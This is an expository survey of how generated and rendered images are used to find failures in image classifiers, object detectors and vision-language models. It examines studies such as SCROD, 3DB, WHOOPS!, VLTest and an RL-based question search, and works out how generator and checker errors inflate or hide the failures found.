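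The linear model affects which generator faults the search finds. It gives each attribute a fixed effect, so if the generator draws rear views badly in every setting, the model soon links "rear" to lower accuracy and the search selects more rear views. An isolated fault like the rainy green dog is harder to predict, because green dogs, mountains and rain may all be fine separately. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss attributes that are difficult only in combination.

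Chance also makes some combinations look worse than they are. If the true accuracy were 90% everywhere, about one of the 1,032 combinations would still score 74% or lower on 50 images. Retesting the worst combinations on new images, as Gao did with web photographs, would correct for this. Le Coz and colleagues suggest something similar, making a rough estimate from 20 images and then using 200 for the combinations worth a closer look. But the generator will make the same mistakes in the new images. Subtracting accuracy on plain generated images, as Vendrow and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because the plain prompt produces no cartoons.

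The tester could ask people to describe the viewpoint, colour, weather and style of each image without showing them the prompt. Covering the ten worst combinations would mean describing 500 images. The tester could then sort the images by what they show and recompute the accuracies.

### Controlling the car one property at a time

Viewpoint and size matter even more for an object detector, a model that must locate each object in an image as well as name it. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) used only a text prompt to ask Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a blue sports car in the centre of the image, turned by 50 degrees, on a grey background. In the four pictures they print, the angle varies and is generally wrong, the frame cuts off part of the car, and one picture confuses the colours of the car and the background.

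Their pipeline gives each property to a separate tool:

1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side.
2. ControlNet redraws the car in the requested colour, following the outlines of the original.
3. Zero-1-to-3, a model that predicts how an object looks from another angle, turns the car.
4. Ordinary image resizing sets the car's size and position.
5. The background is either a plain colour or a scene that Stable Diffusion paints around the car.

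In the last step, the standard version of Stable Diffusion tended to extend the car beyond its outline, turning it into a bigger vehicle, so Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 19,721 images, many of them street scenes. The whole sequence takes nearly a minute per image.

Only the car's size and position are exact, because colour and angle still depend on generative models. Zero-1-to-3 works from a photograph of one side of the car, so it has to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show. Boreiko and colleagues say that the quality of these models limits the control, and they do not report how far the cars' angles were from the requested ones.

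They then tried many combinations on plain backgrounds, with 16 random variations of each, and picked some of the worst. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Car and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car turned by 90°, on blue | 98 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 83 |
| Very small sports car turned by 50°, on grey | 70 | 50 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
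| Yellow sports car from the side, on grey | 94 | 31 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pink smart car turned by 90°, any background | 100 | 100 | 55 | 19 | 38 |
| Very small sedan from the side, on blue | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all combinations | 59 | 30 | 17 | 27 | 7 |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator can't be the cause, because most of these errors occur mainly in one detector. The same reasoning ruled out generator error for most of the fly failures mined with Imagen, and it works well for the second row. Faster R-CNN got all of those images wrong, usually predicting "airplane", while YOLOv5x6 found the car in every one. If the images had lacked a recognisable car, both detectors would have failed.

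The same reasoning makes the first row suspect. All five detectors fail on at least 83% of the images, including YOLOv5x6, which fails on only 7% overall. Their most common wrong answers are an airplane, a mouse (twice), a kite and a giraffe. To turn the car 90 degrees, Zero-1-to-3 has to generate its entire front or back from a picture of its side, and the result may not look much like a car.

The sedan in the fifth row is almost certainly a true failure, since three detectors never miss it. But a tiny shape in the middle of a plain blue picture looks like something in the sky, so "airplane" is an understandable answer. Few cars will look like that in pictures from a camera on a road.

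Painted backgrounds are more realistic. FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach "bus" in all 16 images, while Faster R-CNN made no errors. When the researchers enlarged the car, FCOS got 13 of the 16 right. FCOS also labelled a purple coupe "suitcase" in all 16 images at one angle, but in none after a further turn of 10 degrees. RetinaNet mistook an orange smart car for a truck or a bus but recognised a black one.

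These 16 images are weaker evidence than they seem because they all show the same car against different backgrounds. Enlarging the car leaves it otherwise unchanged, though Stable Diffusion has to generate a new background, whereas turning it or changing its colour requires a new picture of the car, so the change could also remove an odd shape that was in the first picture. Testing several cars per setting would show whether the colour orange causes the failures or only that particular orange car does. Boreiko and colleagues did not test the detectors on photographs of similar scenes.

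### How often generators get attributes wrong

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are old, and newer models follow prompts better. The most detailed human labels come from *FineGRAIN*, which covers 27 types of error. Hayes wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each type and had people judge whether five open generators avoided that error. The table gives the success rates of three of these generators.

| Type of error | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
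|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Texture binding | 43% | 63% | 23% |
| Spatial relations | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Perspective | 33% | 23% | 7% |
| Counting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 27 types | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Colour binding means giving each colour to the right object, which is what failed with the blue car on grey. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 almost always get this right, even for a red sheep driving a white car. Viewpoint and position are still unreliable. Each rate is based on about 30 images, so the true rate for spatial relations, measured at 50%, could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

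Hayes wrote the prompts to provoke errors, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often Flux would misdraw a brown dog on a beach. Counting results vary widely with the prompt. No generator passed the main counting test, in which a typical prompt asks for two red apples and three yellow bananas. In a separate test of difficulty, Flux succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. *Imag-Eval* (2026), which uses its own prompts, reports counting scores of 0.57 for the same version of Flux and 0.27 for Stable Diffusion XL.

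Automatic filters don't reliably catch generator errors. On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, Hayes's judge, which combines a vision-language model and a language model, agreed with people 67.4% of the time, while VQAScore, a common automatic measure, agreed 57.7% of the time. Vision-language models were also more likely to approve an image when given the original prompt.

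### Whether the errors have become rare by 2026

The most recent ratings by people are in *SANEval* (2026). It gives OpenAI's GPT Image 1 (2025) a score of 0.925 for spatial relations, 0.894 for numbers and 0.968 for colour, and Google's Nano Banana (2025) 0.922, 0.868 and 0.905. These scores summarise ratings from 1 to 5, not the share of images that were right. An image with four cups when the prompt asked for three might still get a fairly good rating, but it would be useless as a test of counting.

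Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report pass rates for newer generators, scored by software that people have checked. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, they tested 22 generators on prompts that say which way one object faces and where another object is relative to it. Each scene has one prompt that describes the position as the camera sees it and another that describes it from the first object's point of view, as in "to the dog's left". The table covers the simplest scenes, which have two objects.

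| Generator | Facing the right way | Second object in the right place | Both right | Second object in the right place, object's point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 79.5% | 87.7% | 75.1% | 60.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 77.5% | 94.0% | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 71.1% | 90.7% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 62.4% | 81.8% | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.2% | 50.0% | 15.2% | 32.8% |

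The first three columns give rates from the camera's point of view. Even the best generator draws the object facing the wrong way, or leaves something out, about one time in five. Gu and colleagues had already removed objects without a clear front and poses that couldn't be judged reliably, so unclear prompts are unlikely to explain much of this.

Generators often misplace objects when a prompt gives a position from another object's point of view. If a dog faces the camera, its left is on the right of the picture. In such reversed cases, the 22 generators placed the second object correctly 18.8% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% when the prompt described the same layout from the camera's point of view. They mostly put the object on the side of the picture named in the prompt. A tester checking whether a driving system recognises a cyclist on the left of a car facing the camera would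 therefore get many pictures with the cyclist on the car's right.

People agreed with 87.1% of the software's verdicts on a sample of 120 prompt pairs, compared with 65.0% for a vision-language model judging alone. The software's wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. In the sample, 90.2% of the images it passed were correct, and it passed 86.9% of the correct ones, so the true success rate is about 1.04 times the measured rate (0.902/0.869). If the same ratio holds for GPT-Image-2, its measured success rate of 75.1% corresponds to a true rate of about 78%.

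Generators make other errors on harder prompts. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four generators on the 48 most demanding descriptions from a collection of captioned photographs. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, and both lost points mainly for wrong counts and impossible shapes. One language model wrote the scoring criteria and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro applied them, with no human involvement. This might favour Google's own generator, and a 2.5-point lead on 48 prompts is too small to mean much.

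So wrong colours have become uncommon on prompts with a few objects, but wrong directions and wrong counts are still common. By the formula above, with q = 0.8, a 20-point weakness to rear views would appear as 16 points, which many testers could accept. It is still hard to use generated images to measure a weakness that depends on an exact number of objects, or on left and right from an object's own point of view. All of these rates should be better on the plain, single-object prompts that searches for classifier failures mostly use, but nobody seems to have published human labels for a 2026 generator on such prompts.

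### Artifacts that a quick look misses

A generator can follow the prompt in every respect and still draw an object that couldn't exist. Kamali and colleagues sort such defects, in generated pictures of people, into five categories:

- anatomical implausibilities, such as extra fingers or a neck that is too long
- stylistic artifacts, such as waxy skin or the look of a film still
- functional implausibilities, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
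- violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions
- sociocultural implausibilities, such as soldiers in the wrong uniform.

In annotations of the 218 generated images that viewers found hardest to tell from photographs, functional implausibilities appeared in 58.7% of images, anatomical ones in 51.4% and stylistic artifacts in 39.0%. The other two categories were below 10%. Yet only 21% of viewers' comments mentioned functional problems, compared with 61% for anatomy. Viewers needed time to notice functional problems. With unlimited time, their accuracy on images with functional implausibilities was 18 points higher than after one second, compared with 11 points for the other two common types.

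These defects may be the most troublesome for a test of object recognition because they affect the objects themselves. One of the study's pictures contains a lopsided tennis racket with loose strings, which could mislead a classifier just as a bicycle with merged spokes could.

The researchers selected 450 images from more than 3,000 made with 2024 generators, leaving out obvious fakes. The selected images passed for photographs more easily than 84% of the unselected ones they later made from the same prompts. An automatic search for failures doesn't filter out obvious fakes, so its images probably contain more artifacts than these percentages suggest, at least with generators of that age.

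### Rendering an object whose attributes are known

A 3D renderer removes the doubt about whether an image has the requested attributes. The tester supplies a digital model of the object and sets the angle, distance, lighting and background as numbers, from which the program computes the picture. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that renders such scenes with the graphics program Blender, runs a vision model on them and records which settings led to errors. The paper applies the tool to a ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, using 3D models of objects from 16 classes.

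The classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible, and Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there. They rendered the mug from many angles and, at each angle, changed only the mixture of water, milk and coffee inside. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the angles. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and it shifted towards "bucket" as they added water. An image generator asked for a mug of milk might also change the shape of the mug or the table under it, and the tester would have to rule out those changes as the cause.

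The tool can also test combinations, as Le Coz and colleagues did, but without their doubts about what each picture shows. The classifier easily recognised a rendered orange at double size on most backgrounds, but not in one sunlit mountain scene. An image generator might have drawn that one combination badly. The renderer uses the same orange in every scene, so the classifier's difficulty has to come from the scene or from how the renderer lights it.

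Even when a rendered image's label is known exactly, people may not be able to identify the object from the picture. A mug seen from directly below looks like a disc, but the program will still count "coffee mug" as the only right answer.

### Rebuilding the rendered scenes in a real room

To test whether the failures occurred only in rendered images, Leclerc and colleagues obtained 3D models of a real studio and of objects they could place in it. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They then put the real object in the same position in the real studio, using a phone app to match the rendering, and photographed it. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

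Half the scenes were failures, so guessing would give 50%. Because of this even split, the 85% is the average of two rates, the share of rendered successes that were also successes on photographs and the share of rendered failures that were also failures. The first can't exceed 100%, so at least 70% of the rendered failures also occurred in the real room. Only six of the 36 confusions mined with Imagen appeared at all in web photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the renderer, since Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt each scene, while Wiles and colleagues had to use what a search engine returned.

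Good agreement between renderings and photographs on individual scenes doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of renderings, and that photographing the scenes instead would reverse 15% of the successes and 15% of the failures. The failure rate on photographs would be 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22%, more than twice the rate on renderings. Most of these failures would be on scenes whose renderings the classifier got right.

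The agreement was better for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a hammer and a drill. Scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the surfaces by hand. They suspect more careful adjustment would bring the renderings closer to the photographs, but did not test this.

Even in an easy pose on a white background, the renderings differ from ImageNet's photographs in how hard they are:

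| Object | Accuracy on renderings | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

Each class has a single 3D model, so the 17.5% applies to one bowl, not bowls in general. A text-to-image generator would draw a different bowl each time. It could also draw a crayfish in a net or a dog in the snow from a text prompt, whereas someone has to build or scan a 3D model of the animal before it can be rendered. Boreiko and colleagues cite this labour as their reason for using generative models, and accept less exact control.

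## Vision-language models tested on generated images

In most of the tests described so far, the model has to name one object, so the generator only has to draw that object recognisably. In a test of a vision-language model, the intended answer may also depend on a count, a position or a style, and the generator has to get those right too.

Suppose a generator is prompted for three red cups to the left of a plate. To test a classifier on "cup", the image only needs to contain a cup. But if a vision-language model is asked how many red cups stand to the left of the plate, "three" is correct only if the generator got the number, colour and position right. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all three right in 0.95³, or 86%, of its images. The intended answer is then wrong for 14% of images, compared with 5% if only one of the three had to be right.

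Real generators do worse on some combinations. For example, the best generator tested by Gu and colleagues got facing direction and position both right in about 75% of images. Suppose the model under test errs on 5% of correctly drawn images and the pipeline flags 90% of misdrawn ones. By the formula given at the start, 27% of the mined failures are false if the generator misdraws 2% of the images, and 86% if it misdraws 25%.

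How much a generator's mistake matters depends on the question. If the generator draws four cups instead of three, the answer to "Is there a plate?" doesn't change, but the answer to "Does this text describe the image?" does, because any wrong detail can make "no" correct. If the text describes a different scene, the intended answer is already "no" and usually stays correct despite the extra cup. In a test with both matching and mismatched pairs, nearly all the wrong intended answers will therefore be among the pairs meant to match, so a model that notices details will seem too inclined to say "no". ImageNet-D avoided most of these problems by having vision-language models choose between two object names.

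### Paintings scored by CLIP and by people

Asperti and colleagues tested CLIP on style as well as content, using AI-Pastiche, a collection of 953 paintings that 12 generators made from 73 prompts in imitation of historical styles. CLIP accepts only short texts, so they used a language model to summarise each prompt. The best versions of CLIP matched 89.6% of the paintings to the right summary.

This test is lenient because an image can pass without fully matching its prompt. When asked for two knights fighting on horseback, Midjourney drew only one knight, but the picture still fits that prompt better than one for a garden or a street in Paris. The test also doesn't show whether the generator or CLIP caused the mismatch in each of the roughly 99 mismatched paintings.

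CLIP did much worse on style, choosing the intended one for at most 48.7% of the generated paintings. Asperti and colleagues also tested CLIP on human-made works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and its first choice matched the style in the museum's records for 45.7% of them. CLIP's own mistakes could therefore account for all the style mismatches on the generated paintings, although the two collections contain different mixes of styles.

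A match between CLIP's output and the prompts doesn't show that the generators rendered the styles correctly. Asperti and colleagues looked at the paintings and found the historical styles unconvincing. They suggest that CLIP's output matches the prompts as often as it does because many generators rely on CLIP during training or use. If a generator and CLIP share the same error about what a Baroque painting looks like, CLIP's output will match the prompt even though the painting is wrong.

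The surveys were meant to separate the two sources of error. People compared the paintings made from one prompt and rated each as good, neutral or bad at following it. Asperti and colleagues averaged these ratings and correlated them with CLIP's similarity scores. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with about 0.7 between different people's ratings.

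The gap is probably wider than it appears, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. If any two people correlate at 0.7, one person should correlate with the average of many others at about √0.7, or 0.84, which is the fairer comparison for CLIP's 0.44.

Visible defects explain a little of the gap. Survey participants were asked to consider content, style and defects such as deformed anatomy. A linear regression on CLIP's numerical summaries of the paintings could not predict people's defect ratings (R² close to 0). When Asperti and colleagues combined those ratings with CLIP's scores, the best correlation rose from 0.437 to 0.497, which means shared variation rose from 19% to 25%.

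In another kind of disagreement, people marked the knights picture down for the missing knight, but CLIP gave it a high score. The same happened with a picture that should have shown a kneeling figure offering a white flower to someone in blue but contained only one of the two people. The generator and CLIP were both wrong in these cases, and a search for low CLIP scores would have recorded no failure.

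The surveys show that CLIP is a poor judge of whether a painting follows its prompt, but they don't show whether CLIP or the image generator caused any particular mismatch. Asperti and colleagues report only correlations across the whole collection. They could have counted how many of the roughly 99 paintings that CLIP matched to the wrong prompt had been rated "good" by people, since those would mostly be CLIP's errors. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to content, because people were comparing paintings with each other and a low rating may reflect badly drawn hands rather than a missing knight.

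### Odd pictures, ordinary pictures and photographs

If a model fails on a strange generated image, the cause could be the strange scene or the fact that a generator drew it. Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) ran a control in *Breaking Common Sense* to separate these two causes. Their test set, WHOOPS!, contains 500 deliberately odd synthetic images, such as Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. Thirty designers made them with Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion by replacing one element of an ordinary scene. A typical image took about 25 attempts, and the designers kept it only if nothing else in it was odd and three other people understood the point.

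People wrote the correct captions after looking at the finished images. If Midjourney had drawn Einstein with a book, they would have written "book", and a model that output "book" would have been right. This removes the main way an image generator's error could be mistaken for a model failure.

As controls, the designers made ordinary versions of some of the scenes, and Bitton-Guetta and colleagues used CLIP to find similar photographs. The vision-language model BLIP2 captioned 300 images, apparently 100 of the original scenes, 100 ordinary versions and 100 photographs, and people judged the captions.

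| Images | Correct captions |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 89% |
| Ordinary synthetic images | 90% |
| Odd synthetic images | 49% |

(These figures come from adding up the published breakdown. The text of the paper gives 89% for the ordinary synthetic images.)

BLIP2 captioned the photograph correctly and the ordinary synthetic image wrongly in 4% of the sets of three, and did the reverse in 5%. With 100 sets, chance could move the difference by about six points either way, so synthetic origin probably lowered BLIP2's accuracy by no more than about five points. Oddness lowered it by 41 points. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is "weirdness, not synthesis", which is well supported for these images.

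The control doesn't include photographs of odd scenes. In the notation used for Vendrow and colleagues' baseline, it shows that c₀, the drop in performance caused by using a generated image when the scene is ordinary, is close to zero. It doesn't measure c₁, the drop when the scene is odd, which could be larger if generators draw unfamiliar combinations less well. Some of the missing photographs would be easy to take. For example, BLIP2 described a generated image of ice skates on the wooden floor of a basketball court as an ice rink. Photographing skates on a wooden floor would show whether it makes the same mistake on a real image.

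The result also applies to carefully made images. The designers had discarded many failed attempts, whereas an automatic search keeps whatever the tested model gets wrong. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues also selected the photographs, taking only those with a high score for visual appeal.

Another experiment gave the language model GPT-3 a caption in place of each image and asked it to explain what was odd about the picture. People accepted 33% of its explanations when BLIP2 wrote the captions and 68% when humans wrote them, compared with 95% of human explanations. Because GPT-3 never saw the pictures, the image generator can't be responsible for the 27-point gap that remained with human-written captions.

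WHOOPS! also has 3,374 questions that software generated from the human captions. In a sample of 300, the majority of three people agreed with the answer key 97% of the time. The best model scored 57%, so errors in the key would explain only about three of the missing 43 points, even if they all counted against the model. The scoring method matters more, because only 21% of the model's answers matched the key exactly, and the 57% score relies on another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

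### Changing the picture and the question together

Duan and colleagues designed VLTest to find failures that appear only when the image and the text both change. It starts from a dataset photograph with a known answer. An encoder turns the photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each standing for a recurring visual pattern. VLTest replaces the 15 most common codes with others and turns the grid back into a picture. Language models separately paraphrase the text and swap some of its words.

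The model under test then sees four image-text pairs, all based on a reconstruction of the photograph: one with no changes, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. A joint failure occurs when the model answers correctly on the first three pairs but wrongly on the last. In one example, the original text is "Two women play tennis on a blue court". The new text replaces "women" with "females", and the court in the new image has a slightly different shade and texture. The model accepted the first three pairs as matches but rejected the fourth, although the sentence still described the picture.

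Either change could make the original answer wrong, so VLTest filters the inputs before testing. It drops texts whose meaning has changed, images that differ too much from the original, and pairs whose similarity has moved in a direction that suggests a different answer. The expected answer still held for 86.5% of the changed images before filtering and for 95.4% of those that passed the image filter, though the share is lower among images for which the tested model gave an unexpected answer.

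The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, is shown the original input and its correct answer, and decides whether that answer still holds for the new input before seeing the tested model's response. It rejected 22.5% of the 110,152 apparent joint failures. Checking each change separately would have missed some of these, because in 8.3% of the apparent joint failures neither change altered the correct answer alone, but the two together did. For example, if a photograph shows a navy court and the text calls it blue, the text stays true if the court is lightened to sky blue or if "blue" is replaced with "navy", but becomes false if both changes are made.

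Nine graduate students labelled samples without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 89.5% to 94.6% of the joint failures the judge had confirmed, depending on the task. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 labelled failures. If these rates hold for all the confirmed failures, people would confirm about 72% of the apparent joint failures. A similar calculation gives about 75% for all apparent failures. Both estimates are slightly low because they treat every failure the judge rejected as false.

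These labels cover models trained for particular tasks, such as BLIP and PaliGemma. Duan and colleagues also ran VLTest on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found 112 to 250 joint failures per 1,000 attempts. They don't report human labels for these failures. Since the general-purpose models are more capable, a larger share of their failures could be false.

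A joint failure might suggest that the model has trouble combining picture and text, but usually the two changes just add up. Let η be the model's margin, its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong answer that it gives when both changes are present. If the effects simply add, the margin with both changes should be

η(image changed) + η(text changed) − η(no change).

If the margins are 0.9, 0.8 and 2.0, the sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.3. Each change alone leaves the correct answer ahead, but the sum predicts that the two together will cause a failure. Duan and colleagues found that this sum predicted 83.5% of the joint failures for which they had usable scores. The other 16.5% needed some further interaction between the image and the text.

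None of the failures were repeated on photographs. Reconstructing the photographs alone changed the tested model's answer for 4% to 9% of the starting inputs, even though the correct answer stayed the same, so some failures may depend on traces left by the encoder. When only the text has changed, the tester can check this with one more call to the model, using the original photograph. Checking failures that need a changed image would require new photographs, for example of tennis courts in other shades.

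### New questions about existing photographs

A tester can avoid generated images altogether by searching over questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. One model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph, the model under test answers them, and a third model, the verifier, judges both the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the questioner to earn a higher reward:

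reward = a·d·V·(1 − C) − b·(1 − V)

V is 1 if the verifier marks the question valid, C is 1 if it marks the answer correct, and each is 0 otherwise. d is larger for questions unlike earlier ones, and a and b are fixed weights. The reward can be positive only if the question is valid and the tested model answers it incorrectly.

Every image is a photograph, so depiction errors and generation artifacts can't occur, but drift and missing scenes still can, as with AdaVision's web images. The questions also have no reference answers. The verifier's judgment is used instead, so the questioner gets the same reward whether the tested model or the verifier is wrong. The search can therefore select for questions the verifier gets wrong, just as a search through latent space can select for misdrawn objects.

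The questions become harder to judge. Jain and colleagues give the example of a question about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. "South-west" is a map direction, and its meaning in a photograph isn't obvious.

Training raised the failure rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 32.2% to 47.6% of the valid questions. Jain and colleagues measured this with Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, and compared its verdicts with those of Mechanical Turk workers. The workers agreed with Gemini about whether a question was valid in 80% of 2,000 cases, and about whether the model had failed in 75% of 1,200.

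This agreement, which Jain and colleagues call strong, is compatible with many false failures. Among 100 valid questions from the trained questioner, Gemini records about 48 failures and, if the 75% agreement holds for that questioner, disagrees with people about 25 answers. If half of those disagreements are failures that people reject, 26% of the recorded failures are false. If all of them are, the share is 53%. The 80% agreement on validity is also less impressive than it looks, because Gemini accepted 83% of the questions. If people accept about the same share, a rule that approved every question would agree with them about 83% of the time.

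### A second model as the checker

Both VLTest and the question search use a model to confirm failures because human checking is slow and expensive. This is somewhat circular, since the checker is also a vision model with its own weaknesses.

Classifier errors can also be mistaken for image generator failures. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) searched for generator failures by adjusting the generator's starting noise until classifiers no longer found the requested object in the picture. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, every search succeeded according to the classifiers, but people agreed in only 80.7% of them. A simpler search method succeeded 64.3% of the time according to the classifiers and 12.5% according to people.

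Even the 80.7% depended on a careful choice of classifiers. Liu and colleagues added one that they had trained only on object outlines, because changes in texture and style too easily misled ordinary classifiers. In a comparison of 40 searches with and without it, the share that people confirmed rose from 32.5% to 77.5%.

Liu and colleagues also ran the search the other way, pushing a picture towards a chosen class. This produced distorted images that made no sense to people, but two classifiers, one of them designed to withstand corrupted images, classified them as the chosen class with high confidence. Liu and colleagues don't count how often this happened. One of the distorted pictures contains a white texture with black spots, typical of Dalmatians, so the classifiers may be responding to features like this.

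A checker like this could confirm a false failure. If it accepts a patch of spots as a Dalmatian, it will mark a vision-language model wrong for correctly reporting no dog. An ordinary prompt should seldom produce such an image, because Liu and colleagues optimised theirs to satisfy the classifiers. The risk is greater when the search itself optimises for the checker's score, as Yu and colleagues did with CLIP.

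A checker can also make the same mistakes as the generator. For example, CLIP gave a high score to the picture with the missing knight. A tester screening with CLIP would probably have kept that picture, and a vision-language model that correctly counted one knight would then have failed the test.

Mistakes that the checker shares with the tested model have the opposite effect, because they remove true failures. The invented search with 10,000 images produced 98 true failures and 180 false ones. One possible checker accepts 95% of correctly drawn images and 10% of misdrawn ones, and its errors are independent of the tested model's. Another also accepts 10% of misdrawn images, but on correctly drawn images it repeats 80% of the tested model's mistakes and makes no others.

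| Checker | True failures kept | False failures kept | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 180 | 65% |
| Unrelated errors | 93 | 18 | 16% |
| Shares 80% of the tested model's mistakes | 20 | 18 | 47% |

The checker with shared mistakes looks better in an ordinary evaluation. It wrongly rejects only 78 of the 9,800 correctly drawn images, so it would accept more than 99% of a random sample of them, compared with 95% for the other checker. But those 78 are the images the tester wants to find. These failures may also be the most important ones, since a mistake that two models share is more likely to affect other models.

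Duan and colleagues took several precautions against this. Their judge comes from a different model family than any of the tested models, and their image filter doesn't share its vision component with those models. Giving the judge the original answer also makes its task easier than answering from scratch, though it may bias the judge toward judging that the answer still holds. The annotators did find cases where the judge missed a change.

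People also labeled 200 of the joint failures that the judge had rejected, a direct check on how many true failures it discarded. They agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the task and the reason for rejection. The judge rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures, so on these figures it wrongly discarded at most about 3% of all apparent joint failures.

The question search is more exposed to verifier errors. During training, the verifier and all the models under test were Qwen models. If the verifier and a tested model misread the same detail in a photograph, the verifier accepts the wrong answer, and the questioner gets no reward for a question that exposed a real weakness. Over many rounds, the questioner would learn to avoid such questions. Using Gemini for the final count can't recover them, because it can correct verdicts only on questions that were asked.
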